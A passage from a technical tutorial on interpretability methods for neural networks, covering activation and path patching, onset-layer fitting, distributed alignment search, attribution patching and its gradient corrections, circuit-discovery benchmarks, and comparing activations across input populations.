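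*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that an instruction to avoid a particular word reached the last token late. Replacing that token's stream with one from a run without the instruction had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still read the instruction at other positions. In the last layers, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 when the model had obeyed, but lowered it by up to 0.15 when the model had disobeyed. Averaging over both groups would partly cancel these effects and could make the instruction's effect seem weaker or later than it was.

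### The layer where an instruction takes effect

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used such swaps to look for the depth at which a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out. They built three simple tasks and combined them into two-hop tasks, in which the second step uses the result of the first. Each prompt has content, then an instruction, then a format rule such as "one word". The two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction word.

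| Task | Content | Instruction word | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key–Value | glyph: sigma, fruit: orange | glyph / fruit | sigma / orange |
| Quote Attribution | Jack suggests the park, Ben the river | park / river | jack / ben |
| Letter Selection | The word "moonlight" | first / last | m / t |
| Key–Value, then Letter | color: indigo, animal: camel; return the value's first letter | color / animal | i / c |
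| Quote, then Key–Value | Ava suggests the mall and has a cat; Omar suggests the beach and has a dog | mall / beach | cat / dog |
| Quote, then Letter | Leo suggests the river, Paula the library; return the first letter of the name | river / library | l / p |

They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they copied the residual stream at the instruction word from one prompt's run into the other's and measured the flip rate, the share of the $N$ pairs in which the model then gave the other prompt's answer:

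$$\text{FlipRate}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{patched answer}_n = \text{shifted answer}_n\right]$$

In all three models, the flip rate was high in the early layers and then fell to near zero. The layer where it fell varied with the task and the model, but it was not consistently earlier or later for the two-hop tasks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Pola and Balasubramanian also swapped the stream at the last token. This had almost no effect in layers before the drop and began to change answers shortly after it.

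Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the model has formed the task by the onset layer and then executes it without rereading the instruction word. The curves directly support only the claim that the model doesn't reread the word, because they show when the word's information has left its original position and when it starts to matter at the last token. The two-hop results are consistent with this narrower claim, because only the first hop uses the instruction word.

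Execution could even begin before the onset. The content comes first in every prompt, so attention at the word "glyph" can already retrieve "sigma". Because both prompts have the same content, copying the activation at "fruit" would give "orange" whether it contained the request for the fruit or the finished answer. Using different content in the two prompts would distinguish these cases. If the prompt we copy from had "fruit: melon", the output would be "orange" if the activation contained the request and "melon" if it contained the answer.

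As a control, Pola and Balasubramanian swapped activations at tokens in the content, and the answer never changed. But these tokens come before the first difference between the prompts, so their activations are identical in both runs, and swapping them would give a flip rate of zero in any causal language model. A better control would swap activations at an unrelated word after the instruction.

They also report that swaps at the last token never reached the flip rates of swaps at the instruction word, and suggest that the last token has a weaker influence. But the two curves should have the same maximum, because both swaps should be able to reproduce the shifted run's answer. Copying the instruction word's embedding turns the base input into the shifted one, and copying the last token's stream after the final layer completely determines the next-token prediction. The lower peak may come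 from where the sweep stopped or which token they treated as last, rather than from how the model works.

### Fitting a step to a curve

To get a single onset layer from each curve, Pola and Balasubramanian fitted a step with two levels. They split the curve after some layer $k$, took the average flip rate on each side, and chose the split with the smallest squared error:

$$\min_k \left[\sum_{\ell \le k}\left(f_\ell - \bar f_{\le k}\right)^2 + \sum_{\ell > k}\left(f_\ell - \bar f_{> k}\right)^2\right]$$

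Here $f_\ell$ is the flip rate at layer $\ell$, and each side must have at least two layers. The onset layer is the last one before the break. For example, a network with eight layers might have these flip rates:

$$0.95,\ 0.95,\ 0.90,\ 0.85,\ 0.60,\ 0.10,\ 0.05,\ 0.00$$

Splitting after layer 5 leaves the smallest error, 0.09, compared with 0.24 after layer 4 and 0.56 after layer 6, so the onset is layer 5. The average flip rate is 0.85 before the break and 0.05 after it.

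The method always finds a break, even if the curve has none. When flip rates fall steadily from 0.8 to 0.1, it places the onset at layer 4 with an error of 0.10, almost as small as the error for the sharper curve. Comparing the step with a straight line exposes the problem. For the sharper curve, the step explains 93 percent of the variation and the line explains 88 percent. For the steady decline, the step explains 76 percent and the line explains all of it.

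Real curves can also have no break, or more than one. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) copied the stream from runs with correct answers into runs with incorrect ones and found no layer or group of layers that stood out. In StableLM-2 1.6B, the average effect was at or above full recovery from the earliest layers onward. Fitting a step to such a curve would make small fluctuations look like an onset. If the information leaves a token in two stages, a single fitted step will land on one of them or somewhere in between. It seems better to fit models with zero, one and two breaks, and to report a single onset only if the one-break model clearly fits best.

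Pola and Balasubramanian acknowledge other limits. Their prompts are short and uniform, the answers are single tokens, and none of the tasks require knowledge from outside the prompt. All three models are also from the Llama family, so the similarity across tasks and model sizes may not hold for other models.

### Separating the request from the answer

An earlier study used different content in the two prompts. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that require finding information in a context. They copied the last token's residual stream from one prompt to another with a different context and usually a different request. For example, the base prompt could tell a story about Bob in Paris and ask for his name, while the other could tell a story set in Valencia and ask for the city. The patched model's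 answer then shows what the copied stream contained:

- "Bob" means that the swap had no effect.
- "Paris" means that the stream carried the request for a city, which later layers applied to the base story.
- "Valencia" means that the stream already carried the other prompt's answer.

In Pythia-2.8b, swaps before layer 13 had no effect. With swaps at layers 15 and 16, the model used the base story to answer the copied request, as accurately as it normally answered questions. With swaps after layer 27, it mostly gave the other prompt's answer. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the probability of answering the copied request from the base story reached at least 70 percent of the normal probability.

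Accuracy on the copied request jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, but Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model did much of the processing of the request earlier, at the question's own tokens, and that attention then moved the result to the last token. The same difference between where a result is computed and where it arrives complicates the onset study.

The onset layer can also stay the same while the components involved vary from one input to another. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found attention heads that retrieved the city only when it had a particular name, such as a head in layer 22 that did so for Cusco. Retrieval happened at a similar depth across inputs, but the first component responsible for it could differ between cities.

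### Where influence passes from input to output

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for a similar transition using average activations rather than activations copied from a single run. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 144 prompts such as "Two months from January is". For each layer, they averaged activations over many prompts and subtracted the average at "January" from the average at "February". In the input-centred intervention, they added this difference at "January", which should make the model answer as if the starting month were February. In the output-centred intervention, they grouped prompts by the model's answer and added the difference between two groups' average activations at the last token.

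The input-centred interventions had their main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and the output-centred ones in the last third. Changing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same pattern. This was a useful check because the number isn't a month, so it can't directly resemble the answer.

Haim and McNamee define the change point as the layer where the two curves are closest, with the curve for the number of months representing the input. They repeated the experiment with days of the week and hours on a clock. When they used a rule based on where smoothed curves cross, the change points for the three tasks were within 2.5 percent of the network's depth of each other.

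This avoids forcing a step onto a single curve, but the change point depends on how strong the two interventions are. Doubling the output-centred vectors would probably raise that curve and move the crossing to an earlier layer, even though the network hadn't changed. Norms contribute to the problem because the residual stream and the differences between its averages tend to grow with depth. Haim and McNamee also tested a version that changed each activation's direction but kept its length fixed. The output-centred intervention still worked in the late layers, but the input-centred one became largely ineffective in every layer. This version therefore shows when the last token's direction starts to control the answer, but no longer shows when the input's influence ends.

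### Following a difference from one component to the next

A swap that changes the output doesn't show which path the effect took, because every later component can respond to the new value. Suppose component A changes from 0 to 1. In one network, $B = 3A$ and the output is $B$. In another, $B = 2A$ and the output is $A + B$. Copying A's new value into the original run raises the output from 0 to 3 in both networks, but in the second, a third of the effect bypasses B.

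Path patching measures the influence of one component on another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which analysed how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, describes the procedure for a sending head and a receiving component:

1. Repeat the base run with the sender's shifted value, but hold all the other attention heads at their base values.
2. Record what the receiver would compute in this run.
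3. Repeat the base run once more, replacing only the receiver's activation with the recorded value, and measure the output.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route that passes through them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the prediction. In the example, A's direct effect is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a general way to state and test claims about which routes matter.

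Ordinary swaps can overlook important heads. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the GPT-2 circuit by swapping one head at a time and flagging any whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced one name with another, this method found only one of the three name mover heads. When they used probability to measure the effect, it also missed both duplicate token heads, which detect that a name has occurred twice. These heads act near the start of the circuit, so a search for the earliest relevant head would have picked one that acts later.

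We can also leave earlier replacements in place while making new ones. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) does this from the bottom of the network to the top and then from top to bottom, crediting each newly replaced component with any additional change in the output. In the four-unit network, going upward gives all the credit to q, because copying q also changes r, while going downward gives all the credit to r.

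Huang and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer trained to count letters. Given "vzzvccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. They expected an attention head in layer 0 to collect the count at the "v" after the bar, and another in layer 1 to move it to the colon. To test this, they changed one letter so that the correct count changed, then swapped activations between the two inputs cumulatively. When they started from the bottom layer, the head in layer 0 accounted for the whole effect and the head in layer 1 added almost nothing. When they started from the top, the head in layer 1 accounted for the whole effect and the head in layer 0 added almost nothing. The effect therefore passes through both heads in sequence, with no substantial route around either.

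In a second transformer, trained to add three-digit numbers, the method showed which layer 1 heads depended on the layer 0 heads. Replacing one layer 1 head had an effect when done first, but no further effect once the layer 0 heads had been replaced, so that head relied on their output. Another layer 1 head showed little dependence on them.

For units in parallel, the credit depends on the order of replacement. In the AND gate above, whichever of p and q is replaced second gets all the credit, while in the OR gate it goes to whichever is replaced first. Two heads in the same layer have no natural order, so it is worth trying both orders.

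### Swapping a direction instead of a neuron

A relevant difference may also lie along a direction that no single neuron represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

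$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer "false". The shifted input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true". Copying only $h_1$ from the shifted run into the base run gives a sum of 1.54, so the answer stays "false", even though only $x_1$ changed in the input. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate coordinates. Copying $x_1$ from the shifted run and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true".

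Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation automatically. If $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps only the chosen coordinates, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top} P R\,(h_{\text{shifted}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

so the swap copies only part of the difference. The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables. Training then adjusts the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, until swapping the chosen coordinates has the effect that swapping one of those variables would have. The share of swaps with the predicted result is the interchange intervention accuracy.

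Geiger and colleagues applied this to a three-layer network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs have the same relation, equal or unequal. With 16 neurons per layer and eight learned coordinates for each pair's relation, accuracy was 100 percent in layer 1, 57 percent in layer 2 and 50 percent (chance) in layer 3. Swapping groups of neurons in layer 1 reached at most 73 percent. The network therefore represented both relations in its first hidden layer, which a search by neuron would have understated. The later drop is probably another departure, since the network no longer needs the separate relations once it has combined them.

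Because the method searches for a rotation that works, it can find one by chance. Geiger and colleagues raised the accuracy above chance in a network with random weights by making the hidden layer much larger than the 16-dimensional input. They also measured the trained network's accuracies on the same examples they used to learn the rotation. To find the earliest layer, an investigator should test each layer on new pairs and compare the result with that of the same search in a random network of the same size.

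High accuracy doesn't prove that a layer has computed the proposed variable, either. In BERT, an older language model, swapping 256 learned coordinates in layer 9 had the predicted effect every time, which suggested that they represented whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But a second search split these coordinates into parts that represented the identities of the two words, with 98 percent accuracy. The layer apparently stored the words needed to work out the relation, not the relation itself.

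### When bisection over layers works

Bisection can reduce the number of swaps. If the last token's swap fails at every layer up to some depth and succeeds at every layer after it, five tests are enough to find the boundary among 32 layers. Each test swaps at the middle of the remaining candidates and rules out half of them. The same method finds a departure, with success and failure reversed. But bisection relies on there being exactly one boundary, and testing so few layers can't confirm that.

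The assumption can fail when information travels by parallel routes. Suppose one head moves an instruction word's information to the last token in layer 8 and another moves it again in layer 20, each contributing half the effect. Swapping the activation at the instruction word has a normalised effect of 1 before layer 8, 0.5 between the two heads and 0 after layer 20. Bisection finds layer 8 with a threshold of 0.75 and layer 20 with a threshold of 0.25, but neither search reveals that there are two routes.

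Bisection can miss the earliest effect when effects disappear at some layers and return at later ones. Suppose that in an eight-layer network, swapping activations affects the output at layers 3, 6, 7 and 8. Bisection tests layer 4, finds no effect, and rules out layers 1 to 4. It then finds an effect at layer 6 but none at layer 5, so it reports layer 6 and misses the effect at layer 3.

Dividing a set of components in half has similar problems. If two components form an AND gate and end up in different halves, copying either half alone doesn't change the output. If they form an OR gate, either half is enough, so the search follows one and misses the component in the other. Copying components from the earliest layer up, while keeping those already copied, avoids the first problem. Bisection then finds the depth at which the copied components are first sufficient to change the output, as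 long as copying more of them never undoes the effect. But if an AND gate has one component in layer 5 and the other in layer 12, bisection reports layer 12 and misses the necessary difference in layer 5.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads that consistently push against the correct answer, so copying more components can undo an effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* found that, on one table task that depended on the whole input, swapping any single block at any layer had almost no effect. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes factual recall in a way that would rule out a simple bisection there too. Backup components, which take over when others fail, can create further parallel routes.

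Bisection is rarely worth the risk for whole layers, because testing all 32 takes only 32 runs per pair, and the full curve shows whether there is one boundary, several or none. Smaller units require far more runs. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons at all 15 tokens of the sentence about John and Mary would take 552,960 runs for a single pair, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

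## Estimating effects from gradients when there are too many components to swap

The number of swaps grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand swaps per second, testing all of them would take a month. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effects of all the swaps together. Its errors matter when looking for the first computation to change, because they often affect early components.

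### From a swap to a gradient

The gradient of an output measure with respect to an activation is the rate at which the measure would change if that activation changed slightly. A backward pass computes this gradient for every activation in the network, working from the output towards the input.

Let $a$ be a component's activation in the base run and $a'$ its activation in the shifted run. Let $m(a)$ be the output measure as a function of that one activation, with the base input held fixed. An actual swap measures $m(a') - m(a)$. If $m$ were a straight line, its slope at $a$ would be enough to predict the result. Attribution patching treats it as one, using a first-order Taylor expansion:

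$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The gradient on the right comes from the base run. If an activation rises by 0.2 and the measure rises by 3 per unit of activation, the estimated change in the measure is 0.6. For a vector, the dot product multiplies each coordinate's change by that coordinate's gradient and adds the results.

The method needs one forward pass on each input to record the activations, and one backward pass through the base run. These three passes are enough to estimate effects for all 144 of GPT-2 small's heads and the 552,960 neuron activations it computes for a 15-token sentence.

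### How the estimate misses the first relevant difference

Gradient estimates can go wrong in the four-unit network. Its output is $y = 4r$, where $r = \text{ReLU}(q - 1.5)$, and the input shift raises $q$ from 1 to 2. The table shows the size of each effect.

| Unit | Change in activation | Estimate from base run | Estimate from shifted run | Estimate from averaged gradient | Effect of an actual swap |
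|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| t | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the base run, a tiny increase in q would leave r switched off, so the gradient for q is 0 and the estimate is $1 \times 0 = 0$. The gradient for r is 4, which gives the correct estimate of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Attribution patching therefore ranks r first, gives q the same score as the irrelevant p and t, and places the first relevant difference one layer too late.

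In the shifted run, r is already on and the gradient for q is 4. The estimate has size 4, twice the true effect, because it ignores the half of the shift during which r is off. The estimate still places the change in the right layer.

The estimate for r is exact because only a multiplication separates r from the output, whereas q first passes through a ReLU. In a deep network, an early component usually has many more nonlinear steps after it than a late one, so there are more places where its estimate can go wrong.

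### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with its average along the straight line from the old activation to the new one:

$$(a' - a)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\big(a + \alpha(a' - a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

As q moves from 1 to 2, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 4 for the second. The average gradient is 2 and q changes by 1, so the estimate is exactly 2. This works for any smooth or piecewise-linear network, since adding up the small changes along the path gives the total change. In practice, researchers sample the path at a few points, which brings back some error. With five points, at q = 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, two have a gradient of 4 and the rest have 0, so the estimate is 1.6.

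Giving each of 1,024 attention heads its own ten-step path takes 10,240 backward passes, ten times as many passes as swapping the heads would. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this by moving the input embeddings from one prompt's values to the other's, so that all the components change together. They use five steps, however many components there are.

Moving all components together also changes what the scores measure. In the AND gate $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 4)$, copying either unit alone has no effect. But along the joint path, the gate is open for the last third of the path, so p scores $2 \times \tfrac13 = 0.67$ and q scores $1 \times \tfrac13 = 0.33$. These scores are wrong as estimates of the effect of a single swap, but they identify both necessary units.

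These two scores add up to the whole change in the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in image classifiers. It adds up the contributions of each channel, a set of units that detect the same visual pattern in different places. In ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations at every layer examined, so many units were active but contributed little to the answer.

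### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching misses components in transformers. The first occurs when an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one position. Suppose that position's score exceeds the only other position's by 6, which gives it 99.75 percent of the attention, and the shifted input makes the scores equal. Its share falls to 50 percent, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 1.5 percentage points because the softmax function is nearly flat at the starting point.

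Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all the head's inputs together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The same idea works in the small network, where recomputing r after changing q gives 0.5, and multiplying by the gradient for r gives 2.

The second kind of failure occurs when a component affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the effect through later layers is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10 percent error that turns −0.90 into −0.99 reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To avoid this, one can repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking one of the routes prevents the cancellation, but a network with 32 layers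 needs 32 backward passes.

### A correction for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a swap. They write the activation's change as $\delta = a' - a$ and add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx \delta\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

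Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. If $m(a) = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the gradient alone predicts a rise of 4, and the second term adds the missing 4. A second backward pass computes the product $H\delta$ without constructing the full matrix.

Correcting the gradient estimate with the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function works badly. In the models compared, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost unrelated to it. A correction based on the local value produced errors above 750 percent.

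Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The correction reduced the median error across attention heads by 72 to 90 percent. For MLP neurons, it removed 56 to 67 percent of the error when they swapped the value entering the activation function, but only 2 to 7 percent when they swapped the value leaving it, where attribution patching was already accurate.

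The gains were less consistent for the components with the largest true effects. The table shows the average error on the top five attention heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" refers to sentences like the one about John and Mary, and "years" to prompts that the model should complete with a later year than the one mentioned.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
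|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

In Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one fixed the overshoot, but substantial errors remained in Pythia and on the factual task. These errors may not come from using too few steps, because integrated gradients did slightly worse in Pythia with 35 steps than with ten. Both methods should approach the result of a swap with enough steps, so something other than curvature may cause part of the remaining error.

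Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, an early head, helps detect that a name has occurred twice. It had the seventh-largest true effect in the names task, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. One correction to the method raised it to 12th. In GPT-2, the curvature also varied most along the swaps in layer 0, and much less in later layers. It did not decline steadily in Gemma-2-2B, so the difficulty with early components may depend on the model.

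Zhang and Wang decide which estimates to correct by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first. A ratio near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate completely, and the ratio for head 11 was 1.32. On the GPT-2 names task, correcting only the components with ratios of at least 0.1 gave 97 percent of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28 percent of the computation.

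The small network violates the method's assumptions because its ReLU has a corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. Everywhere else the second derivative is zero, so the one-step correction leaves the estimate for q at 0, while five steps raise it to 1.6. The ratio would flag q, since Zhang and Wang treat the ratio as infinite when the first-order estimate is 0, but it would also flag p and t.

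To explain the method's speed on large models, they describe computing the corrections for all components from one shared product $H\delta$, which also includes interactions between components. Suppose the output is $AB$ and both A and B go from 0 to 1. Changing either alone has no effect, but the shared product gives each an estimated effect of 0.5. Isolating each component's own curvature would take a separate product for each, which would lose much of the speedup.

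### Ranking connections and reading the graph

Researchers often score the connections between components, called edges, as well as the components themselves. In a transformer, every component has an edge from each earlier one, because it reads their outputs from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its inputs, heads, MLPs and output. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) searches these edges by removing one after another and rerunning the model each time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls this prohibitively slow for large networks.

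Edge attribution patching estimates all the edges from the same three passes as before. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

so it combines how much the sender changed with how sensitive the output is to what the receiver reads. The highest-scoring edges form a candidate circuit. To find the earliest relevant component in it, the investigator can proceed as follows:

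1. Keep the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.
2. Discard every component that isn't on a path from the changed input to the output.
3. Sort the remaining components by depth or by position in the text, and take the first.

In the small network, edge attribution from the base run gives a score of 2 to the edge from r to the output and 0 to all the others. This leaves no path from the input to r, so the second step discards r and nothing remains. With integrated gradients, the edges from $x_2$ to q, from q to r and from r to the output all score 2, and q is the first internal component on that path.

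Lowering the cut-off in the first step keeps more edges, which can only move the earliest component to an earlier layer or leave it where it is. An investigator who wants an early answer can therefore always get one by lowering the cut-off. With a low cut-off, the first component will often be an MLP in layer 0 that only processes the changed word, which is close to the trivial answer. It is safer to report the earliest component over a range of cut-offs.

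Hanna and colleagues tested whether such circuits are faithful, meaning that the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit takes its values from the other prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found with integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those found with the ordinary gradient. Integrated gradients also work with output measures that the ordinary gradient can't handle. For example, the KL divergence from the base run's predictions has its minimum, 0, in the base run, so its gradient there is 0 and the ordinary gradient would give every edge a score of 0.

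### Results of the shared task

The circuit competition at BlackboxNLP 2025, which used the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, received eight methods from three teams. The organisers tested each method's circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the network, and plotted faithfulness against size. They then computed two scores from the curve:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. It rewards circuits that favour the correct answer, and higher is better.
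- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. It rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and lower is better.

The table shows results on sentences like the one about John and Mary.

| Method | GPT-2, CPR | GPT-2, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual edge swaps | 2.30 | Not reported | 1.21 | Not reported |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
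| Integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from ordinary edge attribution, two versions of integrated gradients and a method that learns which edges to remove. The edge-selection method resamples the training prompts and drops edges whose scores keep changing sign. It did well on these sentences, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that no method clearly won.

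In Qwen, integrated gradients produced a higher CPR than the actual swaps, possibly because testing edges one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, as in the AND gate. The benchmark doesn't score whether a circuit's earliest component is correct, so a high score doesn't establish that it is.

### Circuits made of learned features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply the same estimates to features from sparse autoencoders. They split each activation into its features and an error term $\epsilon$, which contains whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct:

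$$h = \hat h + \epsilon$$

The features and the error term both become nodes in the graph. If an activation goes from 5 to 8 while its reconstruction goes from 4.5 to 6, the features account for 1.5 of the change and the error term for the other 1.5. When the earliest relevant node is an error term, the search shows where the change occurs but not what it represents.

Marks and colleagues studied how models choose a verb after a phrase such as "The girl that the teacher sees". They found one pathway that detects whether the main noun is singular and promotes matching verbs, and another that carries this information to the end of the clause, where the model uses it. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes (features and error terms) explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers were about 500 and 50,000. This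 comparison favours the features, because each error term can contain a lot of information but counts as a single node. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted both models.

The early parts of these circuits are also the least certain. Marks and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient accurately estimated the effects of most features but underestimated the effects of those in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients instead. When they tested faithfulness, they ignored the first third of each circuit, because early components mostly process particular words and the test sentences used different words. The tests therefore provide little evidence about which feature comes first.

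To build an attribution graph, researchers replace part of the network with a more interpretable model, typically by swapping the MLPs for sparse features trained to imitate them. For a single prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model, which makes the influence of one feature on another linear. A gradient then gives exact direct effects, but only within the replacement model.

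As in sparse feature circuits, error nodes represent what the features fail to reproduce. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not explain why each head attended where it did. This is a serious gap when comparing two inputs, because the first relevant difference may be that a head attends to a different word in each. Each graph would take its own attention pattern as given, so finding the cause would require comparing the two patterns directly.

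### Which estimates to confirm with swaps

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then actually swapping components in order of estimated effect. This removes false positives, which is enough to find a few components with large effects but not to find the earliest one, because a missed component such as q never reaches the top of the list.

The components before the apparent first one therefore need checking too, and swapping them in groups makes this practical. In the pair of sentences where John or Mary gives the milk, the runs differ at only seven token positions. Grouping GPT-2 small's MLP neurons by position and layer therefore gives 84 groups across its 12 layers, containing 258,048 neuron activations in total. If swapping a group changes the output although all its members have estimates near zero, the estimates have missed an effect, and the investigator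 can test smaller groups to find it. In the small network, copying p and q together raises the output to 2, and one more swap identifies q.

Effects within a group can cancel, so it also helps to test different subsets. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with large estimated effects and swap random subsets of the rest, which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect they missed.

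Components worth swapping whatever their rank include those whose activation changes a lot while their gradient is close to zero, and those with a high curvature ratio. Comparing the estimates from the two runs gives another warning and takes only one more backward pass. For q, the estimates are 0 and 4. Their average equals the true effect of 2 only because r switches on exactly halfway. If r switched on at 1.2, the average would still be 2, but the true effect would be 3.2.

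Actual swaps can also improve the estimates that remain unchecked. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, made 256 swaps per layer in Gemma-2-9B, where a layer has 14,336 neurons. They used some swaps to check the largest estimates and the rest to check a sample from the whole ranking, then added the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. This reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same time to check more of the largest estimates. Using the median error of the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks, because those errors weren't typical of the rest.

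The sample also has to be representative of the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from earlier prompts, they reduced the error of average effects on factual tasks by 75 to 79 percent, but increased it by 52 percent for Qwen2.5 on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Neither correction removes the need for group swaps in early layers. Adding the same median to every unchecked neuron's estimate doesn't change their order, so it can't identify an early neuron with an estimate of zero and a large true effect.

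## When a whole population of inputs shifts

Activation patching and its gradient estimates both require two matched inputs, which the operators of a deployed network often don't have. They may instead have a set of inputs on which they know the network behaves normally (the trusted set) and a stream of new requests from different users on different topics. To find which components behave differently than they did on the trusted set, they have to compare distributions of activations instead of individual runs.

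Comparing whole populations of inputs can also give the trivial answer that the embeddings changed first. If this month's requests use different words from last month's, the embeddings have a different distribution, and so does nearly everything computed from them. A null band helps here too, and the operators can build one by splitting the trusted set by week or by topic and comparing the parts with one another.

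### Comparing a neuron's strongest responses

The simplest comparison is made one neuron at a time. *Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) divides a neuron's highest activation on a new set of images by its highest activation on familiar ones, and displays the images that produced the strongest responses. In an image classifier trained on photographs, a neuron that responds to animals in water reached 61.4 percent of its usual maximum on sketches, while one that responds to old buildings reached 86.6 percent.

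A smaller experiment shows how this ratio can mislead. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits, each with its own colour, and the new images used the same colours for different digits. A neuron that responds to digit shape reached 71.3 percent of its usual maximum. Two neurons that respond to colour reached 91 and 83.5 percent, but now for the wrong digits. Ranking neurons by how much their responses weakened would put the shape neuron first, although the colour neurons are more likely to cause mistakes. Sarkar and colleagues examined only the layer just before the output, so their results don't show where in the network a change begins.

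### The Mahalanobis distance

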